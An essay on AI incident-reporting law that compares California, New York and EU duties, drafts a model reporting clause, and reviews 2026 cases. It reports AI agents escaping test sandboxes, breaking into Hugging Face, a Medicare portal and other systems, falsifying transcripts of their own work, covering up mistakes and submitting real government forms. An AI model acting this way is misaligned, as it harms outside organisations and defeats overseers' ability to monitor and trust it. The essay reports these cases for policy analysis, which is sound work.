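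Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these disclosures could reveal research strategy to competitors, or show attackers and misaligned models how to evade safeguards. They propose that developers publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. To limit the cost of testing, they suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They also note that the best models may soon score near the maximum on the benchmarks the paper lists, so a statute should let the regulator choose current benchmarks each year rather than name any itself.

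### Federal bills and the state laws

Congress could replace the state duties with a national one. As of December 2026, it had not passed the AI Incident Reporting Act, the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act, and the FRONTIER Act's co-authors had not agreed on its redraft.

The effect of any federal bill will depend heavily on whether it preempts, or overrides, state law. If Congress sets only a minimum, New York can keep its 72-hour deadline. If Congress bars states from adding to the federal rule, a weak federal trigger could leave regulators with less information than they get now. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

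The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an executive order, issued shortly before the governor signed the RAISE Act, that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes the final law as in tension with the administration's push for one federal standard. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers should prepare to comply with both state laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

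The state laws already provide for a federal duty that does not preempt them. Each state can designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. A federal deadline of 15 days, as in the Kill Switch Act, would match California's but would be hard to call equivalent to New York's 72 hours. New York also requires developers using this option to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time, which takes almost no extra work and means the state regulator does not have to rely on federal officials to pass the report on.

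A drafter shouldn't copy SB 53's exception for federal contracts without changes. The law doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A contract for secret work could therefore prevent a developer from reporting to California. The RAISE Act has no such exception. If a legislature wants one, it should at least require the developer to tell the state that it is withholding a report because of a contract.

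### A model clause

The clause below combines the better parts of these laws and proposals. "The Office" is whichever regulator receives the reports. The rest of the statute would define "frontier developer" and set penalties and confidentiality rules.

> 1. A frontier developer must notify the Office within 72 hours after anyone responsible for testing, monitoring or securing its models learns of facts that give reason to suspect that one of its general-purpose models, whether released, used internally or still in training:
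>
>    (a) entered a computer system without the owner's permission, unless a customer directed it to;
>
>    (b) disabled, evaded or deceived a safeguard meant to contain or monitor it, outside a test designed to see whether it would;
>
>    (c) had its weights copied, changed or accessed without permission; or
>
>    (d) reached a dangerous-capability threshold set by the developer's safety framework or by the Office.
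>
> 2. This duty applies whether or not anyone suffered harm. The developer may report attempts that its safeguards stopped in its quarterly report instead, which must state how many there were and describe the most serious.
>
> 3. The developer must also promptly notify the Office of any other matter that it believes is important to public safety, or that every reasonable developer would consider important to public safety.
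>
> 4. A first notice need only state what happened, which models were involved and whether any danger continues. The developer must send a full account within 15 days, and must correct any error or omission within 72 hours of learning of it.
>
> 5. The developer must take reasonable steps to detect the matters in paragraph 1, and must keep the records needed to investigate them.

| Phrase | Purpose |
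|---|---|
| "anyone responsible for testing, monitoring or securing its models" | Starts the deadline when the people who see the evidence learn of it. At North Anna and Goldman Sachs, the news never reached the people who filed reports. |
| "reason to suspect" | Stops a developer from waiting for proof, for example when a model may be hiding its abilities. |
| "one of its general-purpose models" | Includes models below the computing threshold. |
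| "whether released, used internally or still in training" | Prevents the EU argument about whether a model was on the market. |
| "unless a customer directed it to" | Leaves out ordinary criminal misuse, which could otherwise produce most of the reports. A grave case would still fall under paragraph 3. |
| "meant to contain or monitor it" | Leaves out trivial rule-breaking, such as a coding agent that edits a test. |
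| "outside a test designed to see whether it would" | Lets developers test for deception without reporting every result, but covers a model that escapes from a test of something else. |
| "or by the Office" | Lets the regulator add thresholds if a developer's own are too high or too vague. |
| "whether or not anyone suffered harm" | Includes near misses. |
| "may wait for its quarterly report" | Keeps routine blocked attempts out of the urgent notices. |
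| "no reasonable developer could think unimportant" | Covers obvious dangers that the list missed, without punishing a defensible judgement. |
| "correct any error or omission" | Allows an early notice to be rough, and prevents it from staying wrong. |
| "reasonable steps to detect" | Prevents a developer from avoiding reports by not looking. |

Suppose a developer's framework treats control of critical infrastructure as a dangerous capability. On Monday at 9 a.m., the developer's testers see a model take over a simulated water utility. The developer must send a first notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The notice can be three sentences long and need not explain the method. If neither the framework nor the Office had set a threshold for this, paragraph 3 would still require a notice, because no reasonable developer could think the result unimportant.

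### The objections of burden and vagueness

Companies are likely to complain about the number of reports. The US Chamber of Commerce (2023) objected to proposed changes to the cybersecurity rules of New York's Department of Financial Services, which now also oversees frontier AI. The Chamber said the notification triggers were probably "unworkable", predicted overreporting, and asked for a materiality threshold so that firms would report only events that mattered. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar objection to broad AI triggers.

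A materiality threshold would reduce the number of reports, but it would leave the developer to make the hardest judgement, which is whether an event is serious enough to report. That judgement is less reliable in AI than in banking, because nobody has much experience of which small failures lead to large ones. Paragraph 1 limits the number of reports by defining events narrowly, and paragraph 2 does so by moving blocked attempts to the quarterly report.

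The second of these could matter more. Suppose a developer's agents perform a million tasks a month, and its safeguards stop an improper connection in one of every thousand tasks. If each stopped connection needed its own notice, the developer would send about 33 notices a day. Under paragraph 2, it reports the total once a quarter, roughly 3,000, and describes the worst.

The remaining burden looks manageable for a large company. If a developer sent one notice a week and spent ten working days on each, including the full account, it would need two to three full-time employees. Ten such developers would send the Office 520 notices a year, or about two each working day. A start-up would find this harder, so the Office might give smaller developers longer to send the full account but keep the 72-hour deadline for the first notice.

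Overlapping state laws add to developers' work. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, developers will face requirements from New York, California and Illinois at once from the start of 2027, with different deadlines and, in Illinois, independent audits. Regulators could remove much of the duplication by agreeing on one form and accepting copies of it, even before legislatures agree on what triggers a disclosure.

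Some current laws can fairly be criticized as vague. A developer can't be sure what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means, and the EU's "serious cybersecurity breach" is not much clearer. Most of paragraph 1 is more precise, because staff can usually find out whether a model entered someone else's system or whether somebody copied its weights. "Reason to suspect" still requires judgement, as it does when a bank looks for money laundering.

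Paragraph 3 is deliberately open-ended, so a company could reasonably worry about being fined for a mistake. Lighter penalties and published examples would relieve much of that worry, and a developer that is unsure whether to disclose can send a short notice. An unneeded notice would take a little of the developer's staff time, but a regulator that never heard about a real danger could lose the chance to prevent it.

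The capability trigger in paragraph 1(d) worries me more than either objection, because it could make safety frameworks worse.

A developer that sets a cautious threshold now gains some credit for it. Under the clause, it would also have to report sooner and more often than a rival with a lax threshold, which would give developers an incentive to set lax ones. The Office can reduce that incentive by setting a few minimum thresholds for every developer, beginning with the dangers that are easiest to test. It could then compare developers on the same measures, which present state laws don't require them to use.

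## How the duties worked in the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly left their test environments and acted on other people's computers. California and the EU already required developers to report some incidents, so these incidents tested those duties.

The important dates for each incident are when it happened, when the developer detected it, and when the developer told a public authority. A developer that monitors its models well detects incidents sooner. How soon it then tells an authority about an incident depends on the law and on its own willingness to disclose it.

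| Incident | Event | Detected | Authority told | Event to notice | How the notice came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | 20 July | EU AI Office, by 21 July | At most 12 days | Arguably required in the EU; given before any formal question |
| Three companies (Anthropic) | From April | Late July | European Commission, by 30 July | Up to about 4 months | Volunteered after Anthropic searched its records |
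| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | No formal report to the AI Office | No notice | Arguably required in the EU; the AI Office knew of it anyway |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | About 10 August | Australian government, 10 September | 84 days | Volunteered to the victim |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May to August | Unclear | US government, by October | Up to about 5 months | Volunteered to the victim |
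| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Philadelphia police, early October | 2 to 3 months | Volunteered to the victim |

Google also confirmed an incident during the year, but only after a press report.

In the incidents with a known detection date, most of the delay came before detection. OpenAI took about 53 days to notice the Medicare breach and another 31 to tell Australia. Anthropic took around two months to notice the police tip, then a week or two to tell the police. A 48-hour deadline would have cut about 29 of the 84 days in the Medicare case and none in the Hugging Face case. Three incidents are a small sample, but they suggest that a duty to monitor models would speed up disclosure more than a shorter deadline would.

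### Hugging Face: who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents being tested left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, and others on a model it had not released.

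Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, told law enforcement, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after this announcement, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the discovery to 20 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day, after telling the Commission, as The Indian Express reported.

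The victim therefore alerted the developer, which then alerted the regulator. The legal duties of a victim in Hugging Face's position are also much easier to establish than those of the agents' developer. Mondaq explains that British and European data protection law treats a personal data breach the same way whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

### Why California did not require a report

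California officials said that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a more tentative version of the same conclusion in July. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm on a scale that nobody suffered here. That leaves deception by a model, which has three parts:

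- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes this part much easier to satisfy, because some agents had falsified the transcripts of their own work.
- **It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.** OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, not to deceive, so this part is probably satisfied too.
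- **The deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody, cost little, and was a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

California's position probably depends on the third part, which is a defensible reading, though not the only one. The statute lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of its dangers, and hundreds of agents had just carried out an attack that fell short only in scale. Deciding whether a report was due meant estimating how much more likely a far larger attack had become, and there is no accepted way to do that. Arnold and Llerena object that the law shouldn't require this judgement before a report, because the report is supposed to provide the information needed to make it.

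California might not have learned much from a mandatory report. It would have been due on 4 August, fifteen days after 20 July and two weeks after OpenAI's public statement, and a short description would have met the requirement. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI learned of the breach, and whether anything similar had happened before. The RubyGems and Medicare incidents were similar and both took place before July, although OpenAI may not have known about them yet.

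New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would probably not have required a report even if they had been in force.

### Why the EU arguably did

Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI did have to report the incident to the AI Office. Their argument has five steps.

1. The incident must be "serious". Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public points to a grave breach of fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property, and the attack damaged nothing physical, so on a literal reading OpenAI owed no report.
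2. The Commission's wider reading, which includes serious cybersecurity breaches, must be right. Bastians and Herbosch defend it by pointing out that EU courts consider a rule's purpose and context as well as its wording. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also lists cyberattacks by models among the systemic risks.
3. This breach was serious enough. About 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 joined the attack. They got around the controls that kept them off the internet and apart from each other, and some falsified their transcripts.
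4. The Act must apply to at least one of the models. OpenAI said that it didn't intend to release the internal model, which therefore couldn't have triggered the duty alone. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and even indirect involvement is enough.
5. Once Sol has brought the incident under the Act, the developer must report the "relevant information" about it. That has to include the unreleased model, since it was behind most of the attack.

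The fourth step is the weakest. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the agents had begun escaping but before they broke into Hugging Face. Whether Sol was on the market "before the incident" depends on which of these events counts as the incident. Bastians and Herbosch think this matters less than it seems to, because the Act arguably already covers models intended for the EU market while they are being developed. But if OpenAI had postponed Sol's release by two weeks, a lawyer reading the Act literally could have advised that no duty applied, even though the agents and the victim would have been the same.

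According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, some experts think the Act doesn't cover these incidents because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch also point out that the Act requires developers to carry out adversarial testing, so switching off safeguards for a test doesn't take the model outside the law.

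The argument has strong support in the duty's purpose but weaker support in its text, and a court could decide either way. The argument's length is also a problem for anyone drafting a law. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and a company that wanted to delay could dispute any of the argument's five steps.

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack in time, but that isn't good evidence that the duty works. The Commission had no power to fine OpenAI until 2 August, so the company may have reported the attack out of goodwill, or to start well with a regulator that was about to gain that power. The notice also had limited consequences. GovAI notes that EU law doesn't require independent investigations of incidents, or require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry. The outside investigations of the Hugging Face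 attack were voluntary and limited in scope.

### The breaches that OpenAI did not report promptly

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download software written in Ruby. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. The AI Office nevertheless knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

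The article says the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require reporting, though its headline implies that OpenAI broke the rules. OpenAI could argue that a flood of packages isn't a serious breach, or that attempts to steal credentials don't count unless they succeed. The Hugging Face attack was more serious, but in both incidents agents acted against an outside organisation that many programmers depend on. OpenAI reported only one of them, so it may have read the same duty in two ways within a few months. Bastians and Herbosch take this as a sign that developers may prefer the narrower reading.

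The other late disclosure was OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal. Australia received it 84 days after the breach and, as Fischer and Presta reported, about a month after OpenAI found out.

The breach injured nobody, so SB 53 didn't require a report. The EU AI Act may have required one. Its definition of a serious incident doesn't require the harm to happen in Europe, so a breach in Australia could qualify if it was serious enough and the agent ran on a model the Act covers. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

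Neither law required OpenAI to tell Australia, because both require developers to report to the regulator, not to the victim. Even if OpenAI had complied fully, the portal's owner might not have been informed unless the regulator chose to pass the news on. A disclosure law could easily add a duty to warn the owner of the affected system.

### The visa applications and the police tip

Two of Anthropic's incidents involved no break-in. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself told the government, according to Hoefer, and the department said it had processed none of them and that its systems were never compromised.

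In the other incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The police criticised the delay in detecting and reporting it.

No current law clearly required Anthropic to report either incident. SB 53 might have applied if officers acting on the tip had injured someone, because it requires developers to report a loss of control that causes bodily injury. Anthropic's duty to report would then have depended on what the police did, even though the model's behaviour, and what officials could learn from it, would have been the same.

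These incidents also expose a gap in the model clause proposed above. Paragraph 1(a) covers a model that "entered a computer system without the owner's permission", but the State Department invites the public to use its form, and the police invite tips. Paragraph 1(b) covers a model that evades a safeguard, but it isn't clear that any safeguard restricted the model's access to the live website. Only the residual duty in paragraph 3 might apply, and a developer could reasonably doubt that 20 unfinished applications were important to public safety. LawAI's list of reportable events has a similar gap, unless leaving a practice environment counts as circumventing the developer's controls.

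A small change would fix paragraph 1(a), which should cover a model that "used a computer system, account or website that neither its developer nor a customer had authorised it to use". Coverage would then depend on what the model had been told to do, rather than on whether the website was open to the public. This wording covers the Hugging Face, RubyGems and Medicare portal incidents.

### California's response

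Governor Gavin Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. These were to include a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The agency was also to consider placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, independent checks on the documents the companies file, and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

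An executive order can't amend SB 53, so developers' reporting duties stayed the same, but the politics had changed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts that two years earlier Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a kill switch, and that SB 53 was the compromise that followed.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under the proposals, officials could order an emergency shutdown of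 a dangerous model, and Cal OES would have to investigate after each shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The wider definition matters more than the 48-hour deadline. If SB 53's present definition is read as California officials read it for Hugging Face, the deadline would not have applied to any of the incidents in the table.

The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

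In the same week as the recommendations, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The lawsuit will test a warning that Timothy Laseter, a business professor, gave after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide problems for fear that reporting them would bring punishment or a shutdown.

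The incidents so far don't show whether he is right, because most of the known disclosures came before the lawsuit, when developers had less reason to fear one. His argument is also stronger against punishing a company for what it reports than against requiring the report. A company that fears a lawsuit can lawfully stay silent when disclosure is voluntary, but staying silent is also risky when disclosure is mandatory.

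### A federal demand without a statute

The Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure after Anthropic's announcements in October and told developers to repair any harm quickly. No statute backs this demand, though it sounds like an affirmative duty.

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) stated in September that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The article isn't a neutral source, because it criticises the Trump administration and closely follows the California governor's case for his order. But the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, indirectly confirmed the point. MeriTalk reported that on 17 October he cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which it would have had no reason to consider if developers already had to report.

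The demand may still influence developers. Clayton said that officials had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat. A company that hopes for government contracts or fears an investigation has good reason to comply. However, officials made the demand only after Anthropic had disclosed what happened. If a developer tells nobody, officials have no occasion to make such a demand, and the developer would not be breaking any general federal reporting law.

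The task force has put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Clayton said the process should be timely and comprehensive, and should help companies and agencies coordinate their response. A reporting process is useful even without a legal duty to report, because it gives willing developers somewhere to send their reports. Congress would probably have to pass a law to make other developers use it.

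Shortly after the task force's first formal meeting, three agencies published the voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hoefer describes their main definitions:

- A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
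- A *control near-miss* is an event that fell short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Events caused mainly by an outsider, such as someone who tricks the agent with hidden instructions, don't count as control incidents. Under the practices, developers should also preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

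These definitions fit the year's events better than the statutes do. The Hugging Face case clearly qualifies as a control incident, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like one. Developers can apply the definitions without waiting for an injury or estimating a catastrophic risk. "Significant" is still vague, but a developer can usually tell whether an agent did something it had not been told to do. California's legislature could make the definition binding on the companies SB 53 covers by copying it into that law.

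The practices and Michael's process overlap, but the practices have their own reporting channels, and Michael's process is meant to cover a wider range of events. Unless the administration combines them, an honest developer may have to work out which federal office to tell.

According to Lau and colleagues, House members from both parties have launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what caused an incident and brief Congress on it. The caucus can't compel answers, so it would depend on what those contacts chose to share. Democrats have also signalled that AI companies' disclosure of incidents will be part of their oversight agenda from January.

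### What questions alone would have found

A hypothetical regulator can demand answers from every developer throughout 2026, but developers have no duty to disclose anything unprompted. At the start of each quarter, the regulator asks for a list of every time a model used a computer it was not authorised to use.

By 1 July, the RubyGems and Medicare incidents and the first visa applications had already happened. Anthropic's breaches of three companies dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. But OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach until August, and Anthropic didn't find its three breaches until late July, so on 1 July both companies could truthfully have answered that they knew of no such incidents. By 1 October, they could have listed almost everything in the table, but the authority concerned already knew about most of it or was about to find out.

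Questions about what a company already knows would therefore have added little. A question that required it to search its records could have revealed much more. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found the three breaches, according to Hardwareluxx. If the disclosure on 21 July prompted the review, it took at most nine days. If a regulator had ordered the same search at both companies on 1 July, it might have learned of several incidents before the Hugging Face attack began. But the searches would have had to include the right records, and Anthropic's later discoveries suggest that its first search didn't find everything.

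Before 16 July, an official had little reason to order an expensive search of every developer's logs for a kind of incident that was not publicly known to have happened. Researchers already knew that models cheated on tests, so the general danger was foreseeable, but Arnold and Llerena call the Hugging Face attack the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems that were not yet public.

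After that date, questions became much more useful. When Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it, a regulator could have asked each of the few companies able to build such an agent whether it was theirs, and told them to look for similar events. The Commission couldn't compel an answer until August, and it didn't ask how many incidents there had been until November.

| Incident | Could questions have found it earlier? |
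|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, from 16 July, because the victim had announced the attack |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Yes, if the question required a search of past tests |
| RubyGems | Probably, with a search; the packages were in a public registry, but someone still had to link them to OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | Yes, from about 10 August, or earlier with a search |
| Visa applications | Possibly, if the question covered public websites as well as break-ins |
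| False police tip | Only with a search before late September |

An affirmative duty has the same weakness when the developer hasn't noticed the incident. If the law had required notice within 72 hours of detection, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach in mid-August instead of September, but no deadline could have produced a report in June. On this evidence, regulators need developers to search for incidents under either rule. An affirmative duty has the advantage that it can require developers to keep searching, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for a victim to report that a search is needed.

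### What the record leaves out

The table contains only incidents that somebody disclosed or discovered. Nobody knows how many other incidents there were, so the table can't show a compliance rate or how often developers stay silent. The true average delay may also be longer than the table suggests, because the incidents that take longest to detect may still be undetected.

The incidents the public doesn't know about probably differ from the known ones. Every incident in the table affected an organisation outside the developer, which might have noticed and complained. If a model deceives its monitors inside the company, or a test shows that it can take over a water utility, nobody outside sees it. The public occasionally hears about such events because a developer chooses to publish them. On 16 September, OpenAI released six reports of "concerning" behaviour, including agents that covered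 up mistakes and presented invented data as fact, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. OpenAI chose which reports to release, and outsiders don't know what it left out.

Developers may also have filed reports under SB 53 about other events in 2026, although officials said that the Hugging Face incident didn't require one. Developers file these reports with California in confidence, and LawAI notes that the public receives only an annual summary with combined figures.

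The table also does not show which developer is safest. Anthropic appears three times partly because it searched its records and published what it found. A company that never searched would not appear. If a regulator punished developers for the number of incidents they disclosed, other developers would have a reason not to search.

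## Security secrecy and commercial confidentiality

California keeps developers' incident reports from the public partly because a report might help a rival, which is a matter of commercial confidentiality, and partly because it might help an attacker, which is a matter of security secrecy. People often call both kinds of information "confidential", but the two protections have different legal tests and restrict a regulator in different ways.

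A single report can need both security secrecy and commercial confidentiality. Suppose a developer reports that its model has worked out how to take over a water utility. Attackers could use the method, and competitors would want to know what training made the model so good at hacking.

The table compares the strongest American form of security secrecy, classification, with the protection that federal agencies give to business information.

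| | Security secrecy (classification) | Commercial confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interest it protects | The state's and the public's | The company's |
| Who decides | An official with legal authority to classify | The company at first, then the agency or a court if someone requests the records |
| Legal test | The government owns, produced or controls the information, and its release could damage national security | The information is commercial and the company actually keeps it private |
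| Who may receive it | People with a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know | The regulator, and anyone else the law or the company allows |
| Who may waive it | The government | The company |
| How long it lasts | Usually up to 10 or 25 years, and longer for some subjects | As long as the company keeps the information private |
| Penalty for releasing it | Commonly up to 10 years in prison | For a federal official, up to one year in prison and dismissal |

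### What the US government can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the rules for classification, and any later president can replace it. An authorised official can classify information only if:

- the government owns the information, controls it, or produced it (or had someone else produce it);
- it concerns one of eight subjects, such as weapons, intelligence methods, or science and technology that affect national security; and
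- the official expects its release to damage national security and can describe the damage.

Ownership and control matter most when classification law is applied to AI. If a developer uses its own money and staff to test a model and finds that it could help someone make a pathogen, the result is privately owned and controlled, and the government can't classify it merely because it is dangerous. Classification law doesn't stop the developer from showing the result to regulators in California or Brussels, or from publishing it.

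A federal agency can classify the result of a test that it runs itself or pays the developer to run. If it receives a copy of the developer's own report, it can probably classify that copy, because the agency controls it. But this wouldn't by itself restrict how the developer stores the original or stop the developer from discussing it.

Congress has made two exceptions that cover private information. One is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, whoever produced it, until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On that reading, a weapon design would be restricted as soon as a model produced it, even in a private test. Nobody knows how far courts would enforce this against private citizens. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen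 bomb by a writer who had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after others published similar material.

The other exception is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When someone applies for a patent on an invention that could harm national security if published, the patent office can order the applicant to keep it secret for a year at a time, even if the government has no ownership interest in it. The law doesn't reach a developer that never applies for a patent on a new training method.

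### How agencies protect business information

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer's training methods usually qualify, and the developer can label them trade secrets without an official's approval.

A developer doesn't lose a trade secret by giving it to a federal agency, but someone may request the record under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Act gives the public a right to federal records, with nine exemptions. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Freedom of Information Act* page mentions national security and confidential business information among the exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified material, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government.

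The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps. Under a test courts had used since 1974, the department had to show that release would probably cause the shops "substantial competitive harm". A trial judge found that release wouldn't cause such harm and ordered it. A grocers' trade association appealed after the department didn't.

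The Court rejected the harm test by six votes to three. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. The three dissenting justices would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

Other rules limit the decision's effect. Since 2016, FOIA has allowed agencies to withhold records only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. A federal appeals court held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that under Exemption 4 the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. Another court held in 2023 that information isn't "commercial" just because its release would have commercial consequences. That case concerned the names of companies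 that supplied a drug for federal executions and might face harassment if identified.

The amount of computing power behind an AI developer's next model would almost certainly qualify for Exemption 4. An account of how the developer's agent broke into a hospital's computer systems is less certain to qualify. The developer would want to keep that private too, but the main harm from releasing it might be to the developer's reputation.

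The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal business secrets without legal authority. Agencies must also normally warn a company before releasing information it marked as confidential, and the company can sue to block the release. A developer that reports to a federal agency therefore has legal protection beyond the agency's promise of discretion.

### Banking secrets that belong to the regulator

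American bank regulators use a third arrangement, called confidential supervisory information. It covers examination reports, ratings and related correspondence. These belong to the regulator even when the bank holds copies, though the bank still owns its ordinary business records. A bank can show the supervisory material to its directors and employees, and in some circumstances to its lawyers and auditors, but it needs permission to publish it.

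Keeping supervisory information confidential protects frank discussion between a bank and its examiners, and it prevents a leaked rating from starting a run. But it also kept depositors at Silicon Valley Bank from learning about the bank's 31 unresolved supervisory findings before it failed. The bank couldn't lawfully have told them, and the Federal Reserve released the documents only after the failure.

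An AI regulator should be careful about copying this rule. It would let examiners write candidly about a developer's weaknesses, but it would also stop an honest developer from publishing a critical report about itself. The law could let developers publish a finding once they had fixed the problem.

A related banking rule is more clearly worth copying. A bank can give a document covered by attorney-client privilege to its supervisor, including a state or foreign one, without losing the privilege against anyone else. Lawyers often direct a company's investigation of an incident, so the results may be privileged. Without a similar rule, an AI developer may refuse to share them with a regulator because people suing it could argue that sharing them waived the privilege.

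### The EU's single rule

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, as well as public and national security interests and classified information. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it against cyberattack, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act cover the information regulators obtain from developers of general-purpose models, including trade secrets. A developer therefore can't refuse an information request on the grounds that its training method is a trade secret.

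The Commission and member states can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This could let the Commission compare incident reports with the US federal government. It is less clear whether an individual US state could sign such an agreement.

### What a regulator can receive and pass on

Commercial confidentiality usually limits what a regulator may do with information it has received, whereas security secrecy can prevent the regulator from receiving the information at all.

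Suppose the NSA tests a model and tells the developer, in a classified briefing, that the model can disable power grids. An employee who included that finding in the developer's next quarterly summary to California could go to prison. A state reporting law would be no defence, because federal law overrides it.

A state can't clear its own staff to read federal secrets, but the federal government has a programme for clearing state officials. California officials could see the finding if the federal government cleared them and agreed that they needed to know. A 2007 agreement also lets the EU and the United States exchange classified information. In both cases, the federal government decides what to share.

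The developer can avoid much of this problem by running its own test. If its engineers independently find that the model can disable a simulated grid, they can report that result to California without mentioning the NSA. A state law should say that a classified federal finding doesn't excuse a developer from reporting its own findings. It could also require the developer to say that it is withholding something, unless even that would reveal a secret.

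Export controls can create a similar barrier abroad. Under US rules, a company may need a licence to send controlled technical information out of the country. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Depending on what such controls cover, a developer might be free to send a document explaining how a model works to officials in Sacramento but need a licence to send it to officials in Brussels.

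Regulators need rules on who else may see the information they receive. SB 53 exempts incident reports and quarterly summaries from California's public records law. The state can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

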